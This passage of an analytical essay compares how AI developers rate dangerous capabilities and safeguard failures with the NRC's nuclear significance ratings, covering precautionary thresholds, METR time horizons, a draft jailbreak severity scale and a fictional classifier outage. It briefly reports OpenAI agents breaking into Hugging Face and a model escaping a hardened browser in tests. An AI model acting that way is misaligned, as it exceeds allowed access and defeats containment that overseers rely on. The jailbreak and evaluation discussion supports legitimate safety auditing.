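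On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, a browser component. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

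OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work. It also paused some training for two weeks, but this was after the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the rating.

In this case OpenAI used the precautionary rating to gain time for better tests. Experts could check in days whether Astra's attack on a browser worked, but the threshold for ChatGPT agent and Opus 4 was harder to test because it concerned what a novice could do with a model's help over a long period.

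### Mythos 5 and a threshold not crossed

In June 2026, Anthropic considered two levels of chemical and biological capability for Claude Mythos 5. The first, CB-1, is close to the old ASL-3 threshold and concerns the help a model could give people with basic training. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model had passed this threshold, so it treated the threshold as passed.

A model crosses the second threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whose skills currently limit work on new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. But Anthropic called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success, and might already replace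 top experts in a few areas.

If Anthropic had applied the same rule-out standard to CB-2 as to CB-1, so much doubt would probably have put the model over the threshold. Instead, it made something closer to a best estimate. The wording of the threshold also mattered, because a model that doubles an expert team's chance of success could add a great deal of risk without replacing anyone on the team.

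Anthropic still added safeguards. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has programs that restrict advanced biology, and only vetted users can apply for full access. But Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 controls against theft, while admitting that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting around them. In September Anthropic again judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". By then it stated outright that the model had CB-1 capabilities. That does not prove that Opus 4 had them 16 months earlier, because Mythos 5.1 is much stronger.

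### Was the caution warranted?

The best direct evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices published in 2026. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. The models were from about the same time as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the result suggests that planning trials like Anthropic's may exaggerate how much a model helps someone in the laboratory.

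But too few people finished for the trial to settle the question. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95 per cent interval for the models' effect runs from cutting the completion rate by more than three quarters to nearly tripling it. If the models had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The trial also measured ordinary novices over a limited period, whereas a developer worries about the rare person who persists, and newer models may help more.

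The precautions could have been reasonable even if neither model was dangerous. Under the cost-ratio rule, a low probability of a mass-casualty attack can justify a precaution that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both expected their first safeguards to affect only a narrow range of legitimate use. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for giving ChatGPT agent a High rating without definitive evidence. The argument is weaker for Astra's restrictions, which can slow down people trying to fix security flaws before attackers find them.

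One precautionary rating that later proved correct is little evidence about the accuracy of the others. Neither developer has published how often a model turned out to be past the threshold after the developer could not rule that out. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard is moderately cautious or produces mostly false alarms.

### From 11 hours to more than 270

A result can also be unsettled because testers have to choose how to score it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on a single scoring choice.

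The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, the model would need them under two of the three scoring methods. Rerunning the tests would not remove the disagreement, because it does not come from chance. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest figure is in the range it trusts. This is a good reason to distrust the other two, but it does not show that the lowest is correct.

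A developer using the rule-out standard would act on the highest figure it could not rule out. A developer making a best estimate would first have to decide which scoring method fits the danger. In either case, if the developer published only one figure, readers could not tell which choice had produced it.

### Safety margins at Google and in the EU

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, applies caution earlier, by setting an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level. The threshold flags a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. If a critical capability level corresponded to a test score of 80 and models typically gained ten points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 70 or lower.

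When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, but does not necessarily treat the model as dangerous. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. This avoids repeated false alarms, but it also lets Google revise a limit after a model has crossed it. Google admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

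Google may also consider other companies' models. If a public model has similar abilities and few safeguards, Google judges that releasing its own probably adds little risk. That may be a realistic estimate for each release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Google's buffer mainly covers the first of these. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so two developers could follow it and reach different decisions on the same evidence. A developer that has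 already rounded up a capability rating could also count the same uncertainty twice by adding the margin.

### A scale for jailbreaks

None of these schemes rates a failed safeguard. The closest counterpart to the NRC's colour ratings comes from an AI developer. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The company noted that no agreed scale existed, although developers and governments needed one to discuss the risks consistently.

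US officials and Anthropic lacked a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. The officials had acted against Anthropic's new models on national security grounds. According to Sherwood News, Anthropic said the evidence was a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that the government had described verbally. Anthropic thought the problem was minor and said that other companies' models might share it.

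The draft covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

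This part of the scale is realistic. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner detects it today, so the same output would score zero.

The final step, however, biases ratings upward, because assessors may raise the initial score but never lower it. Suppose a quarter of initial scores are one level too low, a quarter are one level too high and the rest are correct. Even perfect reviewers could correct only the low scores, so a quarter of the final ratings would still be too high and none would be too low. NRC panels, by contrast, consider evidence for both higher and lower ratings.

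Anthropic's draft would not work well for rating the inactive classifier. The classifier was switched off, so nobody needed a jailbreak to get past it, and none of the draft's four scores depends on how long it was off, which is what the auditors know best.

Regulators have come closer to ranking harm than to ranking safeguard failures. The EU Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other serious harms. A safeguard failure with no known harm has no obvious place in this scheme. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, has proposed a minimum standard for safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Auditors could use it to decide whether a safeguard is good enough, but they would still need a scale for how much a failure matters.

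### When developers rate themselves

A developer that rates its own model has a reason to rate it low, since a high rating can delay a release and require expensive safeguards. But a developer may also benefit from a high rating, which it can use to show customers and governments that it is careful, protect itself from blame, and advertise how capable the model is. If the safeguards are already built, as Anthropic's were for Opus 4, a high rating is less of a burden. A precautionary rating therefore does not prove that the developer judged independently of its own interests, though none of this shows that any particular rating was insincere.

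The rule-out standard corrects one bad incentive by counting missing evidence against the developer. If a developer needed stronger safeguards only after someone had proved a model dangerous, it could gain by not looking for proof, much as the missing inspection at Davis-Besse helped keep that reactor running. Correcting this incentive matters because good evidence is scarce. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

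The correction works only if someone checks the tests, because a developer could otherwise satisfy the standard with a test that most dangerous models would fail. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards, and at Anthropic, an internal officer makes the final decision on how a model affects the company's risk assessment. Both companies use outside testers, but they do not make these decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

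Developers also choose what to compare their results with. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and the comparison does not show whether that rate is acceptable for a model rated Critical.

Outsiders who find a weakness have little power over how a developer rates it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI, the organisation he leads, but dispute how severe a problem is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act. FAR.AI tests for such weaknesses and would benefit from stronger rights for testers, but the arrangement he describes still leaves the final rating with the company that would bear the consequences of a high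 one.

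## Using the worst case to screen and realism to rate

An auditor can first estimate a finding's worst case to see whether the finding is minor, then make a realistic estimate if it might not be.

If the worst case is Green and the true risk cannot exceed it, the finding is Green, and analysts don't need to settle the uncertain details. Suppose the pump in the earlier example had passed a test only six days before it failed. The longest possible exposure time would give a ΔCDF of 9.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the analysts could clear the finding without knowing when the pump broke. A Red worst case doesn't settle the rating, because the true risk could still be any colour.

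This order saves work but does not by itself make ratings more accurate. In the earlier set of 1,000 findings, conservative bounding flagged 310, including all ten serious ones. Auditors who used it only for screening could safely clear the other 690 and analyse the 310 realistically. But if they made the same mistakes in that analysis as before, they would still miss three of the ten serious findings. They would catch more only if they used the time saved to collect better evidence.

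### From screening questions to a detailed evaluation

The NRC has used this order for operating reactors since it introduced the colour ratings. Inspectors first use screening questions to clear low-risk findings so that NRC staff can concentrate on the rest.

If a finding does not clear the screening, inspectors may make a simplified, deliberately conservative assessment. The NRC lets them stop there if the result reflects their basic understanding of the risk. Otherwise, qualified analysts make a detailed evaluation and replace any simplified assumptions they know to be wrong or incomplete for that finding. The NRC has since shortened the sequence for plants at power, so a finding that fails the screening goes straight to a detailed evaluation or to another procedure.

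The final rating is supposed to follow the realism rule and drop the earlier caution. But if staff stop at the simplified assessment, a cautious estimate meant for sorting findings can become the final rating. An AI auditor who copied the method would need to check for this, because a detailed evaluation will often be impossible.

### Appendix M

The NRC rates findings that reactor models handle badly under a separate procedure, Appendix M of its ratings manual, titled *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*. The NRC created it in 2006, after a staff member's formal dissent and an inspector general's audit led to a review of the rating system. Staff have used it for wrongly packaged radioactive shipments, which the normal procedure was not written to cover, and for portable emergency equipment whose reliability was poorly understood.

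Before staff can use Appendix M, a panel of managers normally has to agree that no other procedure fits. Staff may not use it merely because the usual method gives a colour that seems too high or too low, which stops them from choosing the method that gives the answer they want. They must instead keep the colour and seek a departure from the Action Matrix.

In the 2024 edition, staff begin with a rough estimate based on "reasonably conservative assumptions". For example, they give operators little or no credit for fixing the problem during an accident. They record the most important assumptions, how changing them would affect the result, and what information is missing. If the estimate is Green, they clear the finding.

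If it is higher, they consider six factors: the remaining layers of defence, the safety margin, how widely the problem extends, how badly the equipment was degraded, how long the problem lasted, and whether operators could have recovered. They may add other considerations, but should ask whether another decision-maker would have raised the same ones. The managers then weigh everything and choose a colour.

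The NRC gives no weights for this last step, so two panels could reach different colours from the same file. NRC staff started work on a more formal, quantitative way to combine the considerations, but dropped it after receiving feedback and as use of the appendix declined. A panel could also count one fact twice, since a long exposure time can raise the first estimate and then be used again as a reason to rate the finding higher. The NRC warns staff who use the first estimate as an anchor that they may have biased it deliberately.

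### From "worst case" to "reasonably conservative"

The first step used to be stricter. In the April 2012 edition, the NRC told staff to begin with a bounding evaluation, "i.e., worst case analysis", if they could. By January 2019, the NRC had replaced this with the reasonably conservative wording, which it kept in 2024. It issued another edition in April 2026.

Almost any finding looks serious under the worst imaginable assumptions, so screening with a strict worst case clears very few findings. A reasonably conservative estimate makes screening more useful because it clears more of them, but it will occasionally clear one that it should not.

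The step's purpose also broadened. In 2012 staff used the estimate only to see whether a finding was Green, but the later editions let them exclude any colour they reasonably can. A high-leaning estimate can exclude only the colours above it. A White result, for example, makes Yellow and Red unlikely but leaves Green possible. To exclude Green, staff would need a low-leaning estimate that still came out above 10⁻⁶.

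It can also be hard to tell which assumption is the cautious one. The NRC points out that in a complex system, an assumption that seems to give the worst result may give only a "local maximum". For instance, an auditor who assumes that a misuse classifier was off for all traffic could understate the harm, because staff would probably notice a total outage within the hour, while a partial one could last for days.

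### Flood barriers at Arkansas Nuclear One

In January 2015 the NRC used Appendix M to rate a finding about flood protection at a two-reactor plant in Russellville, Arkansas. According to NS Energy, inspections had revealed more than 100 defects, including seals that had deteriorated and barriers that the designers had specified but nobody had installed. Floor drains could also have carried flood water from unprotected buildings into one that held safety equipment.

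The operator, Entergy, made a realistic estimate. It put the ΔCDF from external flooding at 7.99 × 10⁻⁷ a year for each reactor, according to the NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2015). Including internal flooding raised the total for Unit 2 to 1.36 × 10⁻⁶. On these figures, the finding would have been Green for Unit 1 and White for Unit 2, but the NRC rated it Yellow for both. The Yellow band starts at about 12 times Entergy's estimate for Unit 1 and seven times its estimate for Unit 2.

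The NRC gave two main reasons. One was that nobody could estimate the frequency of an extreme flood with much confidence. If a flood above ground level would almost certainly damage the core with the barriers defective, ΔCDF would be about the same as the flood frequency. One such flood in 200,000 years would make the finding White, one in 20,000 years would make it Yellow, and one in 2,000 years would make it Red. No river has records long enough to distinguish these possibilities. Entergy calculated a maximum flood level of 353.8 feet above sea level, just over two inches below the ground at the site. The NRC neither accepted nor rejected that figure.

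The other reason was easier to check. Entergy had argued that staff could protect the plant with sandbags and a temporary barrier, or cool the reactors with a portable pump. NRC inspectors found that some of these plans were more complicated than Entergy had claimed and others would not work as described. The NRC still gave Entergy some credit for them, but less than Entergy wanted.

The first reason alone would not have justified Yellow, because the uncertain flood frequency could also have been lower than Entergy's estimate. The inspectors' check of the recovery plans is better evidence, since it showed that the estimate was biased low in at least one respect. But the NRC chose the colour on qualitative grounds, so an outsider cannot reproduce the rating from this evidence as they could a calculation.

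### When the imagined harm has no ceiling

Worst-case screening can clear a finding only if the worst case has a limit. A reactor model sets that limit with a finite list of accident sequences. The classifier's auditors assumed the worst at every step without such a limit, so even a nine-minute outage would have failed the screening.

The NRC's guidance on workers' radiation doses addresses a small version of this problem. When a worker narrowly escapes an excessive dose, an inspector could imagine almost any accident. The NRC (2026) limits the inspector to a reasonable scenario in which a minor change in circumstances would have caused the overexposure. The operator is still held responsible if only luck prevented the overexposure, but not for remote possibilities.

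Until August 2026, a substantial potential for overexposure could make a finding greater than Green. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed this potential from the rating criteria, and it now only helps to show that a deficiency is more than minor. The agency moved potential harm from rating to screening. The change may go too far, because some near misses reveal a serious weakness and should be evaluated realistically. The same notice removed another criterion in response to the 2025 executive order on the NRC, so the agency may also have wanted lighter oversight.

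AI auditors could borrow the idea of a minor change in circumstances, but they would also need evidence that limits what could have happened. The following table illustrates what might count as such evidence.

| Evidence | What it can limit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the failure | The number of chances to exploit it | Someone may use an answer long after the failure ends |
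| Who had access | The number and type of possible attackers | Attackers may steal or share an approved account |
| Logs | What users asked for and received | Logs may be incomplete, and do not record later actions |
| Remaining safeguards | How many dangerous requests still succeeded | The same trick may defeat several safeguards |
| Tests of the model | How much an answer could add to an attacker's abilities | Testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability |

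For example, if the auditors take ten times their invented median as a plausible high value at each of the four steps in the classifier example, the product is 10,000 times the combined median, or 3 × 10⁻³, which is far into Red. An outage of nine minutes instead of nine days would give attackers 1/1,440 of the opportunity. If the risk falls in proportion, the high estimate for the shorter outage is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, or White.

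Suppose the first estimates had not counted the model's own refusals, and tests then showed that, even with the classifier off, the model refused at least nine in ten dangerous requests from persistent testers. The high estimate for the nine-minute outage would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the auditors could clear that outage. The nine-day outage would still be Red at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and would need a closer look. With a ceiling, screening can separate the two outages.

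Some failures have no such ceiling. If someone steals a model's weights, the thief can run a copy indefinitely, without the developer's logs or other safeguards. In that case the auditors should skip the screening and go straight to the response.

### The classifier outage from start to finish

To illustrate, the procedure below adapts the NRC's stages to the fictional nine-day outage. Its deadlines and figures are invented, and it leaves out the tests of refusals just described.

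On the first day, the auditors calculate the high estimate of 3 × 10⁻³, which neither clears the finding nor rules out any colour. They therefore issue a provisional rating of "unresolved, possibly Red" that expires after 45 days. They do not call the finding Red, because the estimate shows only that they cannot yet rule Red out. They also list their main assumptions and the evidence that could change them, as NRC staff do under Appendix M.

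The developer immediately takes measures that it can reverse. It restores the classifier, adds an alarm in case the classifier stops again, and requires a second person to approve changes to how traffic reaches it. It also suspends the automatic deletion of logs, because lost logs cannot be restored. Until the review is finished, it restricts detailed answers on the most dangerous topics. This restriction inconveniences some legitimate users, so it should end first.

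The auditors then review the logs of the 400,000 unprotected conversations. The restored classifier flags 600 of them, and reviewers read only those to protect privacy. Requests disguised well enough to fool the classifier matter little here, since they would have got through even if it had been on. The more likely error is that a reviewer mistakes a dangerous conversation for a student's homework. To measure how often this happens, the auditors secretly add 100 test conversations they know to be dangerous. The reviewers catch 95 of these and find no dangerous conversations among the real ones.

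The review would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding a dangerous request that had got through, so the probability that one did falls to about a twentieth of the earlier estimate. The table shows the result with complete logs and what it would have been if some or all of the logs had been missing. It keeps the earlier assumption that the 95th percentile is 100 times the median.

| Share of unprotected traffic with logs | Median | Mean | Chance of Yellow or Red |
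|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁷ (Green) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (Yellow) | 10.5% |
| 60 per cent | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ (Green) | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ (White) | 6% |
| All | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ (Green) | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ (Green) | 1% |

The auditors had decided in advance to rate by the mean, so the final rating is Green. They publish it with a 93 per cent chance that Green is correct, 6 per cent for White and 1 per cent for Yellow or Red. They describe their confidence as moderate because the logs were complete but the last two steps, from a useful answer to an attack, are still guesses. They also disclose that the mean is near the boundary with White. If the reviewers had caught 93 of the 100 test conversations instead of 95, the rating would have been White.

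The review could also have raised the rating. If it had found that a capable person had received a dangerous answer, the first two steps would no longer be uncertain. Multiplying the medians for the last two steps, 2.5 and 2 per cent, would give 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is Red. The developer would then have to find out who the person was and warn the authorities, without waiting for the auditors to decide on the colour.

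Before publishing, the auditors should check whether the same lapse switched off the classifier at other times. When a security deficiency has several examples, the NRC rates it by the most significant one. That rule would work badly here, because each outage gave attackers a new opportunity. Three outages with a mean of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ each would together be rated White, although each one alone is Green.

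### Provisional ratings that become permanent

The auditors should decide in advance what happens when an unresolved rating expires. They should require a final rating based on the available evidence, as the NRC does. Letting the rating lapse to Green could reward a developer for waiting, while changing it to Red would penalize a developer even when the missing evidence had never existed. With no logs at all, the classifier's final rating would be Yellow, with low confidence. The auditors could allow one extension if they named the evidence they expected and published the reason for the delay.

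The temporary measures need their own expiry dates, because a restriction can easily outlast the rating that justified it. Deadlines also have to suit the evidence. The 25 days that were enough for Astra might be far too few for a question about novices.

In Arkansas, the preliminary rating was Yellow, and so was the final rating 135 days later. The preliminary rating may have influenced the managers, or it may have been right. A regulator would have to compare many preliminary and final ratings to tell which. If the two rarely differed even when important new evidence had arrived, the preliminary stage would be a formality.

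### Developers who delay the evidence

Operators that don't respond to a preliminary rating from the NRC face consequences. In one letter, the NRC gave an operator ten days to state its intentions and 30 days to submit a written response. If the NRC heard nothing within ten days, it would issue its decision. The operator would lose its right to appeal if it neither responded in writing nor requested a conference.

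AI auditors could set similar deadlines, but these would not remove every reason to withhold evidence. In the classifier example, sharing clean logs lowers the rating from Yellow to Green, but a developer whose logs show a dangerous answer would be rated Red if it shared them and only Yellow if it lost them. Auditors should treat missing logs as a warning sign unless the developer can show that it lost them for an unrelated reason. They should also treat the failure to keep logs as a separate finding, with a penalty large enough that developers don't gain by destroying bad evidence.

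Very short deadlines also have a drawback. The NRC found the faults in Entergy's recovery plans because it took the time to inspect them after the conference. With only a day to decide, it would have had to accept or reject the plans without checking them.

### Two numbers for one finding

A reader who sees both a worst case and a best estimate may assume the higher number is the true one, or that the auditors could not decide. A developer could accurately quote the lower number, and a critic the higher one.

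Auditors can reduce this problem by presenting the two ratings in different forms. During the review, they can describe the worst case in words, such as "unresolved, possibly Red". Afterwards, they can publish one colour, which determines the response, and a sentence on how likely each of the other colours is. The initial worst case belongs in the supporting documents, with an explanation of why the auditors no longer rely on it.

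Publishing only the colour would be simpler, but engineers deciding what to investigate further could not tell a well-understood Green finding from a doubtful one. Before adopting a format, auditors could show sample notices to engineers, officials and journalists and ask them how serious the finding is and what should happen next. If most readers of the two-part notice named the worst case as the rating, the auditors would need to rewrite the notice.
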